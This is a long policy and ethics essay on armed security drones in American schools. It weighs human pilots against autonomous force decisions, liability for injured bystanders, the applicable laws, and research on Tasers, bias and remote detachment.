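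The same arithmetic applies to people, so it supports human control only if the pilot makes fewer mistakes or has better information. A pilot who wrongly judged 1% of innocent people to be attackers would also pick out ten of them for every real one. With this many false alarms, using force requires much stronger evidence than sending an alert. Sending an officer to check ten false alarms may be acceptable if it helps find an attacker, but spraying or ramming ten innocent students would not be.

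### How well people decide

Psychologists have tested how people make this decision, though mostly not with drones. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues had participants play a simple video game in which pictures of Black and white men appeared, each holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Participants pressed one button to shoot armed men and another to leave unarmed men alone. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide not to shoot an unarmed man if he was white. When given less time, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

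In a later study (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers were faster and more accurate than members of the public. The officers' reaction times showed a similar racial bias, but race had much less effect on whether they chose to shoot, which suggests that training or experience helps. In a 2016 study by James, James and Vila that used realistic video simulations, however, officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. The effect of race therefore seems to depend on the task, and these experiments cannot give a single figure for how biased a drone pilot would be.

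Correll's results are relevant to the idea that a person who is safe will judge calmly and fairly. The participants sat at a screen, in no danger, and still made biased mistakes when they had to hurry. In that respect they were more like a remote pilot than an officer in physical danger.

Distance does have some advantages. FLETC, which trains American federal officers, warns that officers who have to use force may experience tunnel vision, stop hearing sounds around them and forget parts of what happened. A remote pilot might suffer less from these effects, although watching an attack on children would presumably still be stressful.

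The pilot, however, is limited by the camera, which shows only what is in front of the drone and flattens distances. From near the ceiling, it may show the top of someone's head but not their hands, and motor noise can drown out speech. If the video freezes for half a second, the pilot may see a man holding a gun he has already dropped. Extra cameras and colleagues can make up for some of this, and a school drone team may even know more about the building as a whole than an officer who has just run in. Correll used still images with no information about what had happened before, so his results don't measure how much this extra help would matter.

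The premise that a remote pilot can judge threats reliably is fairly convincing when the pilot has a clear view, knows something about what led up to the moment, and has time to look again. It is weaker when the pilot has a poor picture and only a second or two to decide. The pilot is then doing roughly what a detector does, and there is little reason to assume they will do it better.

### Robots have no life to protect

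Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case for letting robots make these judgments, in works including *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), though he was writing about war. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure is an enemy may shoot first, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, since it risks only damage. It also feels no fear or anger, and Arkin thinks it could avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit expectations. He argued that such robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect.

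The argument applies to police. According to *Policing Police Robots*, the legal standard assumes officers who are afraid for their lives, and courts give them a lot of leeway even when the fear turns out to be mistaken. The article raises the question of whether a robot should therefore have to meet a narrower standard. The Barnes case shows how large the difference could be. The lower courts excused Felix because he could have died when the car moved off. If a robot had been hanging from the car instead, the only grounds for force would have been that Barnes was leaving a stop over unpaid tolls, unless he was endangering someone else.

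This is a good argument for using robots, but much of it does not require them to be autonomous. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva makes the same point about remote control, since the operator does not have to shoot first to avoid being shot. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) argue in *Robocops to the Rescue?* that fewer face-to-face encounters with the public could reduce police misconduct, and a piloted robot would also reduce those encounters. Reason, a libertarian magazine, is less sure that safety leads to restraint, because officers may use force more readily when it puts them at no risk.

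Fewer human weaknesses therefore separate a remote pilot from software, but the pilot can still be angry, tired, prejudiced or afraid for the children on the screen. Software does not get tired or angry, but it can be biased. Asaro points to automatic taps that fail to detect dark-skinned hands and face recognition that works less well on some groups, and argues that designers must deliberately look and test for such problems. One advantage of software is that testers can show it the same scene thousands of times and change only the person's skin colour. But any bias they miss will be repeated in every school that installs the software.

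Asaro accepts Arkin's premise that a robot has no life to protect, but draws the stricter conclusion that it has no right of self-defence and could use force only to protect a person. Because a robot can safely take a blow, it should also try things that would be too risky for an officer, such as grabbing the weapon or putting itself in the way. He thinks a machine clever enough to judge a threat accurately would usually be clever enough to stop it without violence. This seems right for a sturdy ground robot facing a man with a club, but it is less helpful for a two- or three-pound drone facing a gunman, since the drone cannot hold him or shield anybody.

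Arkin and Asaro also differ over what the machine should be compared with. Arkin compares it with soldiers as they actually behave. Asaro thinks that current police practice is far too low a standard, and that some of his objections would hold even if the machine met a higher one. He argues that a program that uses force because someone's features match a pattern treats that person as an object and gives them no chance to explain. A speed camera does this too, but a driver who was taking a woman in labour to hospital can appeal against the fine, while no appeal can undo an injury or a death. A supporter of Arkin could reply that an officer's bullet cannot be undone either, and that the person it hits would probably have preferred the more accurate machine. That reply would be strong if the machine were more accurate, but nobody has yet shown that it is in schools.

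Asaro does not support human-piloted force, however. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) called on researchers to stop designing "any robotic systems that deploy violent and lethal force against humans", which, taken literally, would include a drone with a pilot.

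## Responsibility and the law

Another argument for having a person decide on force concerns what happens after a mistake. It has four premises:

1. When force wrongly injures someone, some person should have to answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame a person only if they could foresee the harm and had enough control to prevent it.
3. When software chooses whom to use force on, there may be nobody who meets both conditions.
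4. When a person decides on each use of force, that person meets them.

This argument would still apply if a drone's software made fewer mistakes than a human pilot in recognising threats.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in the third premise. People normally blame a machine's operator for misusing it, or its manufacturer for building it badly. Matthias argued that neither kind of blame fits when a machine keeps learning while in use, because the manufacturer cannot predict what it will learn and the operator cannot fully control what it does. If the machine then hurts someone, it may not be fair to blame anyone.

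In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

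Most security software is more conventional than this, and a gun detector may not change at all between updates. Even so, Isaacs and colleagues describe robots as "unpredictable by design", because a robot's behavior depends on how its programs interact with each other, the operator's instructions and its sensor data.

Remote control seems to close the gap in responsibility. Shortly after Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, Scherer (2016) considered the case in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*. He thought legal liability was the same as if the operator had walked over and placed the bomb himself, because a person had controlled all the robot's significant movements.

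The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people can be responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. A company that put an untested armed drone in a school could not excuse itself by saying it could not have known which student the drone would hit. American law can also make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that police should perhaps face more liability as their robots become more autonomous, to discourage them from handing difficult judgments to the robots.

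An injured student could therefore get compensation even if no individual deserved much blame. But the student might also want someone to explain the decision, and a court could not question software the way it could question a pilot.

How much it matters to have a pilot who can be held responsible depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose autonomous drones wrongly injured two students a year and piloted ones injured five. Few parents would accept three more injuries a year just to have a pilot to blame. The argument for a pilot is more persuasive when nobody knows which kind of drone would injure fewer people, as is now the case in schools.

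### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenged the fourth premise in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing readings, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish argued that later accounts emphasized the pilots' errors more than the role of automation, which had left them short of practice and then disconnected at a very bad moment.

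A drone pilot could end up in a similar position if software picked out a student and left the pilot two seconds to approve the spray. If something went wrong, the company could point to the pilot's approval. A rule that merely required a human in the loop might make accountability worse, because there would always be somebody to blame. The accountability argument therefore supports requiring meaningful human control.

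### An injured bystander

In a hypothetical case, a teacher at a Florida high school sees a boy in a grey hoodie carrying a handgun and presses her panic button. The team in Austin hears screaming and launches the drones. As one drone comes round a corner, its pilot sees a different boy in a grey hoodie, holding a dark phone, and mistakes him for the gunman, who is on another floor. The boy does not respond to the loudspeaker, so the pilot sprays him with pepper gel and then rams him with the drone, and he loses the sight in one eye.

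The teacher is hardly to blame. She accurately reported what she saw and left it to other people to check the alert and decide whether to use force. But if the drone had acted by itself, her pressing the button would have been the last human action before it hurt the boy. Removing the pilot could therefore make her the crumple zone, because the company's lawyers might argue that she had set the drone off.

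On Scherer's view, the pilot is in the same legal position as someone who sprayed the boy by hand in the corridor. That seems fair if the pilot had a clear picture and time to look again, but less so if a colleague had already marked the boy as the gunman, the commander had ordered the attack and the video had frozen. Isaacs and colleagues warn that people who share a decision from a distance may each feel less responsible for it, though they also say a group may stay calmer. Jacobs reports in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack* that some of the company's team are as young as 18. It would be convenient to blame an 18-year-old drone racer for a badly designed system, but someone that young probably couldn't pay much in damages.

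The company is the strongest candidate because it trains the pilot, supplies the drone and runs the control room. American employers are also generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the boy could sue the company for what the pilot did. The company could not easily claim that the injury was unforeseeable, because its chief executive, Justin Marston, has acknowledged that the drones could injure bystanders.

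Marston argues that less-lethal force makes mistakes less serious. He told the Pembroke Pines News (article also published by Coral Springs News as *Broward schools picked for drone program aimed at stopping shooters*) that an error would do far less harm than "taking the wrong kid off to gun trauma surgery". This is probably true of most errors, but the boy's injury is still permanent. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round, but its description of the insurance did not mention ramming. Insurance could pay for the boy's treatment, but it would not establish who had made the mistake.

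Whether the police share responsibility depends on who authorised the force, and the company's account has changed. In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise any force against an attacker. In the same month, Coral Springs News described an app through which operators had to seek authorisation from police and school resource officers. By October 2026, according to Police1, Marston was saying the company would ask local police for permission but would not wait for approval in an emergency.

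This exception is reasonable, since an attacker could shoot several people before a deputy responded. But it probably covers almost every real case. The company says it will activate the drones only for active shooters, whom it aims to reach within 15 seconds, and any active shooting would almost certainly count as an emergency. In practice, then, the company decides whether to use the drones, and its request to the police is closer to a notification.

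A deputy who approved the spray would bear some of the responsibility. But he might have tapped the screen while running towards gunfire, without seeing what the pilot saw, and so become a crumple zone himself. If no deputy had answered, the police could reasonably say they had authorised nothing.

The district might say the same. Broward's superintendent said in November 2025 that the programme would "strengthen our ability to respond swiftly and decisively". Nearly a year later, the district said it had not authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. If the boy went to school there, the district could argue that it had never agreed to let anyone spray him. But failing to authorise something is different from forbidding it, and a court might think a district careless if it let a company install drones with pepper gel without settling whether the company could use the gel.

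Yona notes in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that schools have a duty of care towards their students, and that someone suing a school must show that the district's negligence caused the injury. It is unclear how far legal immunity would protect the district. Yona also raises the opposite claim, in which a student who was shot at a school without drones argues that the district should have bought them.

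The boy has too many people to blame, and each of them can point to someone else. This problem is different from the gap Matthias described, and having a pilot does not solve it. A contract could settle much of it in advance by naming the person who must approve force and stating what happens if that person does not answer. The contract should also require the company to record what the pilot saw.

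Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund for people whom police robots injure, modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. Vendors and buyers would pay into it, and would pay more for more dangerous products. A similar fund for schools could pay the boy without making him prove which of these people was at fault.

### Force rules for a pilot in another state

The pilot in this case works in Texas for a private company, and the boy is in Florida. A Florida sheriff's policy on force binds the sheriff's deputies, but it would bind the pilot only if a contract or some other rule extended it to him. The constitutional test for force applies to public officials, but courts sometimes treat a private company as part of the government, for example when it acts jointly with officials. A company that protects a public school, trains with deputies and asks them for permission to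 use force might be treated this way.

If it did, its pilot might be easier to sue than a deputy flying the same drone. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and courts often interpret this narrowly. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in which a police dog injured a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police could not release a dog on someone who was lying down, but the court did not consider the two situations similar enough. Hardly any cases involve drones, so a deputy might well escape liability. The immunity might not protect a private pilot, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) that guards at a privately run prison could not claim it.

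If a court did not treat the company as part of the government, the pilot would have to follow the same criminal and civil law as anyone else. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the injury happened, which here is Florida. American states generally allow people to use force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect someone from an imminent attack. The pilot could therefore have a defence if his mistake in picking the wrong boy was reasonable.

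That rule makes sense for a passer-by who tackles a man he thinks is about to shoot. It seems too lenient for a trained team that is in no danger and has planned for the situation. Scherer thinks police should follow the same policy on lethal force whether they use it in person or remotely. Isaacs and colleagues want much stricter rules for robots, including a strong duty to de-escalate, approval from a supervisor and an independent public review of every use of force. Their position is more convincing, since existing rules give officers leeway partly because officers face danger. Their proposals are for police, however, and a private pilot may currently have fewer written rules to follow than a deputy who is risking his life.

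### What the law requires

Hamilton and Shackelford found significant gaps in the rules for police robots, which leave many departments with little guidance. The rules for private drones in schools are even more limited. The table lists the main laws and official standards that might apply.

| Rule | Does it require human control? | Does it ban the weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana's Act 521 | Silent | Silent |
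| Florida's school drone funding | The request budgets for pilots but does not require them | No |
| Georgia's school drone funding | No requirement reported | No ban reported |
| Florida's law on armed drones | No | Yes, though its application to pepper gel is unsettled |
| Federal law on armed drones | No | Yes, if the weapon is "dangerous" and the operator has no authorisation |
| San Francisco's 2022 decision | No | It bans deadly force by police robots, whoever controls them |
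| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk AI systems | No |
| UN standards on less-lethal weapons | They assume that an officer decides | No, but they restrict its use |

Louisiana has gone furthest in legislating specifically for school drones. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 488* (2026), which became Act 521, allows the state to choose a vendor and one to four schools for a pilot programme. The vendor must keep the schools' maps confidential and coordinate its training procedures with the state police and the sheriffs' association. From the end of 2027, the education department must report on the results every year. The Act has no provisions on who flies the drones, what they carry or when they may hurt someone, so its text does not rule out a fully autonomous drone with pepper gel.

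In Florida, Marston himself filed the funding request for the first pilot program. The Florida Senate's *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025) sets aside $72,000 for four drone pilots and five support staff, and $350,000 for 20 boxes of drones and their installation. The plan is clearly for people to fly the drones, but the request does not require this or set any rule on force. Its proposed measures of success are a reduction in violent events, response and intervention results, and surveys of how safe people feel, with no measure of false alarms or injuries to bystanders. Lawmakers have since approved another $564,500, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026).

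Accounts of Georgia's $550,000 appropriation likewise describe the money and the schools but don't mention any conditions on control or force. Federal money may also become available. Blad reported that in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee said schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on "American-made, non-lethal drone systems". That wording doesn't restrict who controls the drones.

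Florida also has a general law on armed drones, which may matter more than the funding request. Section 330.411 of its statutes prohibits operating a drone with an attached weapon, as defined in the state's weapons law. That definition includes a "chemical weapon or device", with an exception for small self-defence sprays that people carry on them. Pepper gel on a drone does not fit the exception very well. A court might try to reconcile the ban with any funding, because it would be odd for the legislature to pay for something its own law prohibits, but the wording leaves room for a challenge.

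Section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits anyone from operating a drone equipped or armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA authorises it. A dangerous weapon is one that can readily cause death or serious injury. Pepper gel may not meet that definition. Ramming is more dangerous, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a drone that is itself used as a weapon.

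It is also unclear whether the ban applies in a school corridor. UC Drones' *Common UAS Policy Considerations*, a University of California guide, treats drones that fly only indoors as exempt from FAA regulations, although they still count legally as aircraft. But section 363 is an act of Congress rather than an FAA regulation, and it contains no exception for indoor flight, so the guide's exemption does not settle the question. If a drone crossed a courtyard, it would be harder to argue that federal rules did not apply. A pilot in Austin would also need permission to fly a drone outdoors in Florida, because the FAA generally requires operators to keep their drones in sight.

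Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states that had addressed weapons on police drones by 2023: Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Minnesota, North Dakota, Utah and Virginia. These laws differ, and North Dakota's, for example, prohibits lethal weapons but not less-lethal ones. Laws written for police may also not apply to a private company. In 2023, legislators in New York proposed banning police from using force by robot, while a California bill would have required local approval first. By contrast, a 2025 Texas proposal would have let schools use drones in place of the armed guards that state law requires, according to DroneLife.

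At the end of November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use human-operated robots to kill when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option. The board voted on the policy because a California law requires police departments to get local approval for their policies on military-style equipment. Only a few senior officers could authorise lethal use. The police said they did not plan to put guns on the robots but might use explosives, according to FindLaw. After a public backlash, the supervisors unanimously reversed the decision on December 6 and sent the policy back to a committee.

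Human control was therefore not enough to make the policy acceptable. EFF, an American digital rights group, describes San Francisco as the first city to ban police from using robots for deadly force, but considers the ban too narrow. It wants cities' bans to cover drones and less-lethal force, including pepper spray and physical strikes. Such a ban would prohibit both of the main methods a Campus Guardian Angel drone uses against an attacker, at least if police were flying it.

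The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that directly requires human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. For most systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police.

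Article 14 would not apply to every security robot. A drone that a pilot steers without any AI is outside the Act, and a detector that only looks for guns is not clearly on its list of high-risk uses. A patrol robot that recognises faces is more likely to count as high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

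The UN's standards are not binding and mainly cover when officers may use force. Under the Basic Principles of 1990, governments should control the use of less-lethal weapons and evaluate them carefully to reduce the danger to "uninvolved persons". In 2020 the UN human rights office published more detailed guidance on particular weapons, under which an officer should use hand-held pepper spray only when there is reason to believe that someone faces an imminent threat of injury. The boy with the phone was uninvolved and threatened nobody, but the spraying might still have met that test if the pilot reasonably believed that he was a threat. A school that wanted to protect others like him would need to require better evidence before anyone used the gel.

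## Force used from a distance

The person on the screen cannot hurt a pilot in a control room. Critics of remote weapons think this safety will lead pilots to use force too often, while supporters think it will let pilots hold back.

Jacobs reports that Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU and a critic of the school drones, said people will overuse force if it is easy, remote and a "zero risk proposition". Stanley had made the argument at more length in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (2016), after Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot. He accepted that this might be appropriate in extraordinary cases, but worried more that police might then use the same machine in the much larger number of less serious situations. He expected less-lethal weapons to make overuse more likely, because police would think less was at stake. He also expected flying drones to be worse than ground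 robots, because they are faster and can work further from their operators.

Supporters also base their argument on the pilot being out of danger. The company's chief drone pilot, Christian Van Sloun, said his drones could go round every corner first "because we don't care if we get shot". A pilot who is not at risk can also take another second to look at what someone is holding. Friedman and colleagues explain that all twelve members of Axon's ethics board took a version of this argument seriously because a remote Taser might replace some police shootings.

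Both sides could be right, because being safe removes one reason to use force and one reason to hold back. An officer who would have fired out of fear will probably fire less often from a control room. An officer who is merely impatient with someone, and who would hold back in person because a struggle might hurt them both, may use force more often. In a school shooting, being safe also gives the pilot less extra time than it seems to, since children may die while the pilot waits. The pilot's safety should help most when the armed person is alone, for example in an empty classroom.

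The case for an armed drone also depends on what it would replace. Friedman and colleagues compare more than a thousand fatal police shootings a year in the United States with 11 police killings in Germany and three in England and Wales. Some board members therefore thought that armed drones might be justified in the United States but not elsewhere. In a country where police rarely shoot anyone, a remote Taser would mostly replace talking, waiting or physical restraint.

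### What happened when police got Tasers

Hardly any police have armed drones, so the board looked at what happened when officers got ordinary Tasers. Axon agreed to pay for a review of the research, and the review found only three studies that could separate the effect of the Taser from other causes.

In Chicago, only sergeants and field training officers carried Tasers until March 2010, when the department issued about 400 to patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses police records of about 36,000 incidents from 2005 to 2015 to compare the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. This comparison should remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a rise in crime.

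For the first two and a half years, patrol officers used force about 10% more often than they would have without Tasers, although the result was only marginally significant. Tasers replaced some milder force, but Taser incidents outnumbered the incidents they replaced. In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers. After that, total use of force was about 14% lower than it would have been without Tasers. Fewer officers were hurt, but injuries to civilians did not clearly change.

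Ba and Grogger infer that training matters. Their inference is plausible because Axon had added material on health risks and officers' legal liability to the training. They could not test it, however, because sergeants and patrol officers retrained at the same time.

The result for guns is the most relevant to the board's hopes. Ba and Grogger found no significant change in how often patrol officers used guns in either period, and reported the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). But only 733 of the incidents involved a gun, so the estimates are imprecise. For the period after retraining, the central estimate is a fall of roughly a third, with a margin of error that runs from a much larger fall to a moderate rise. The Chicago data therefore give the board's hopes little support but do not refute them. They also exclude suspects under 18, which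 is a serious gap when considering schools.

The Las Vegas experiment had more encouraging results. Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010), in *The impact of TASERs on police use-of-force decisions*, randomly gave some officers Tasers and put all of them through the same training scenarios. In the most dangerous scenario, where the suspect's weapon was a cinder block, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers fired their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with Tasers, according to Ba and Grogger. Officers with Tasers also used pepper spray and batons less against aggressive suspects. Officers with and without Tasers behaved the same way towards people who resisted only passively, which is slight evidence against Stanley's worry.

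The groups were small and the setting was a training exercise. The researchers chose a cinder block partly because it left officers more options than a gun would have. The board also pointed out that the officers were in no danger. That is a good reason to doubt that the result applies to ordinary patrols, but it matters less for drones, because their pilots are in no danger either.

By contrast, *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) found that British police used force more often on shifts when an officer carried a Taser. The trial involved the City of London police, who do not usually carry guns. For a year from June 2016, it randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one, according to the University of Cambridge. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the other shifts.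 Their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the increase across the police force was 23%.

The officers fired the Tasers only twice, so almost all the extra force took other forms, such as restraint or handcuffing. Ariel argues that the sight of a weapon makes some people more aggressive, and that officers then respond with more force. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, which fits this explanation, but the numbers are tiny. Officers might also have been bolder because they had a Taser nearby. Ariel thinks this less likely because complaints did not rise (five on Taser shifts and nine on the others), though these numbers are also too small to be strong evidence.

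Friedman and colleagues note that the trial did not randomise which officers carried Tasers, so the more aggressive officers may have volunteered first. This could explain part of the 48% rise, but it is a poorer explanation for the 19% rise among colleagues who carried no Taser.

In all three studies, the officer stood in front of the suspect, so none of them tested remote control. They show that a less-lethal weapon may add to the force police already use instead of replacing their guns, and that the effect can change over time. The early Chicago results partly support Stanley's prediction. The later ones suggest that overuse is not inevitable, but assuming that a private company's pilots would improve in the same way would be risky.

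If Campus Guardian Angel keeps to its rule of using drones only against active shooters, it will have few chances to overuse them. The risk of overuse would grow if the company relaxed that rule or used the drones in other settings. Jacobs reports that it has already held demonstrations for oil and gas producers, financial firms and retailers. In a shop, a drone would more often replace a guard asking someone to leave than a police officer firing a gun.

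### Detachment in remote operators

Friedman and colleagues are also concerned that remote operators become detached from the people they hurt. Researchers studying military drones have noted that targets appear as figures on a screen and that teams often decide together whether to use force. Some scholars think this could dehumanise the target and weaken each operator's sense of responsibility.

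Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s give some reason to think people are more willing to hurt someone from a distance. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. 65% continued to the maximum shock when the man was in another room and they could not see him or hear his voice. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

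Military drone crews, however, often see their targets more clearly than Milgram's participants did. A crew may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and keep the camera on the site after the strike. In a 2013 study of US Air Force pilots, Jean Lin Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots had about the same rate of mental health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 Air Force drone operators in 2014 and found that roughly 4% reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder.

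These findings make it hard to believe that drone crews generally feel as if they are playing a video game, but they do not show that crews use force carefully. Someone can fire too readily and feel terrible afterwards, and long shifts can distress even operators who never fire. A better test would give the same scenario to people on the scene and people at a screen and compare how soon each group used force.

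A school drone pilot would probably see the attacker for only seconds, too briefly to learn anything about him as a person. The pilots also train against mannequins, and some come from competitive drone racing. Van Sloun compared the work to "cheating in a videogame after you die". He was talking about the drone's ability to take risks, so it would be unfair to read the remark as indifference to students. Even so, the company could reduce the danger of detachment by training pilots with role-players who surrender, plead or turn out to be innocent.

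### Speaking and surrendering

A person can often make force unnecessary by saying something, putting a weapon down or raising their hands. This works only if they know what the robot is telling them to do, the robot or its operator detects their response, and someone can stop the attack.

*Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) explains that under the laws of war, soldiers must spare anyone who has clearly shown an intention to surrender, and must do everything feasible to check that a target is not protected. Police and guards have even less excuse for ignoring surrender, because they can usually justify force only while the person is still a threat or resisting.

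Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could not talk to someone well enough to calm a situation down. People might also not know how to behave in front of one, and if someone panicked, the machine might mistake the panic for a threat. The claim about talking is weaker now that software can hold a fluent conversation. The point about panic is stronger, because a frightened 15-year-old may not believe that a machine can understand "I'm putting it down", and may run instead.

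Campus Guardian Angel's drones carry a two-way radio. The company's Khristof Oborski explained in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators can try to talk the child into putting it down. This is probably the best argument for having a person at the controls. The child can explain that the gun is a toy, or ask for a parent, and the operator can change the plan in ways nobody anticipated.

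Oborski said the pilots go straight to ramming or pepper gel if the attacker is already shooting. That is reasonable, but the attacker may still surrender a moment later. He might drop the gun during the drone's final run, when the motors and siren would make him hard to hear. Pepper gel in his eyes would also make it harder for him to follow orders. A human operator gives him a real chance to surrender only if someone is watching and listening for signs of surrender and can call the pilot off. The published descriptions of the team do not mention anyone with that specific job.

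### The dignity argument

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if the machine recognised every surrender. They argue that anyone who deliberately harms a person must first consider that person's worth, which requires some understanding of what a life means. Software lacks this understanding and selects people by measurements such as their weight or body heat. When it attacks someone, even the right target, nobody has considered that person's worth. Human Rights Watch makes this argument about killing and calls the reduction of people to data "digital dehumanization".

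Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016, was an early advocate of this view and applied it to police as well as soldiers. He thought the case against autonomous weapons was even stronger in policing, because police have a duty to protect the public and their decisions about force call for more personal judgment. He also had doubts about remotely applied force. In 2014 he told a UN committee that officers' reduced personal involvement made it less clear who was responsible when something went wrong, according to Common Dreams (2014). In his report to the UN, he warned that the label "less lethal" could lead officials to stop checking whether the level of force was too high.

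One objection is that human force is often undignified too. An officer who beats a man out of hatred understands that he is hurting a person, but it is hard to see why this harms the man's dignity less than software spraying him by mistake would. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that people violate rights, sometimes terribly, but replies that people can respect rights and can understand the consequences when they do not. Sharkey (2018) reviews the debate and shows that writers mean different things by dignity, which makes it hard to say what a machine would violate. She thinks campaigners should not rest their case on dignity alone.

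Dignity seems to be a reason to prefer a human decision when the person and the software would do about equally well. Like accountability, it would hardly justify choosing a pilot who injured more students. The argument is also weaker for pepper gel than for killing, and it supports a human pilot only if the pilot has time to consider the person on the screen.

### Public trust in armed robots

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues have run several experiments on how people view armed security robots. In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues showed 200 people a video of an autonomous robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal device on one of them, and the video left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did.

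A later experiment with 320 people used a similar video but varied the robot's reliability and what participants learned about its intentions. Reliability affected how much participants trusted the robot. They were also more willing to see such robots in military settings than in public places, which suggests the robots may also be less welcome in schools.

Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2022) ran the experiment closest to a comparison of human and autonomous control. They described a security robot to 340 people and varied how much authority it had to make decisions and whether it was meant to protect others or itself. People trusted the robot more when it was meant to protect others, and this seemed to matter most when the robot could choose how to act. The results do not show that people simply trust a robot more when it has less authority.

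The participants in all three experiments were online volunteers who judged a robot that could not hurt them. A student who might meet the drone in a corridor, or someone who has had bad experiences with the police, could feel differently. Bill King, the company's co-founder, told Dawn that people are often reassured to hear that AI does not operate the drones. This is believable, but it is a seller's impression of his customers. People can also trust an unsafe machine, so trust would be a poor reason to install a drone that did not work.

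### The case against any force by robot

EFF and the Policing Project both oppose police using force through robots, even when a person controls them. EFF says cities should not buy armed robots or drones. The Policing Project's moratorium would also stop police from using robots to physically threaten people, though it could end once a task force had studied the subject. Stanley is slightly more permissive and would let police use force remotely through ground robots in rare emergencies, but the ACLU supports a ban on armed police drones.

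The Policing Project argues that armed police robots are too risky for now because police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability. It adds that there is too little research on how armed robots affect people. Its proposed task force would set standards for safety and accuracy and consider removing immunity for injuries caused by recklessness or negligence. The task force would also find out what the public thinks, especially in the communities where police are most likely to use the robots.

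EFF also objects that the school drones might hit a bystander or someone trying to help. The attacker might shoot at the drone and hit students running away behind it, and it is unclear whether the pilot could see them. The public demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions, so they provide little evidence about these risks. EFF also fears that drones in schools would make armed drones seem normal and that police would then use them for other problems.

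A further reason for legislation is that voluntary restraint by companies does not last. EFF cites Adam Bry, the chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, who said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. Axon's pause also supports EFF's point, since it did not stop another company from installing armed drones in schools. Lawmakers who want to keep armed drones out of schools will need to pass a law.

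The four members of Axon's board who voted for a trial made the serious objection that a ban would give up the chance to replace some police shootings with a less deadly weapon. Some of them thought it particularly important that elected officials would have to authorise any use of the drones first.

The eight who voted against the trial objected that the board had designed it for an ideal police agency, but its success would lead to sales to many other agencies. Even a careful seller could not control whom those agencies hired. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Florida which found that, in an average year, police agencies in the state employed nearly 1,100 officers whom an agency had previously fired.

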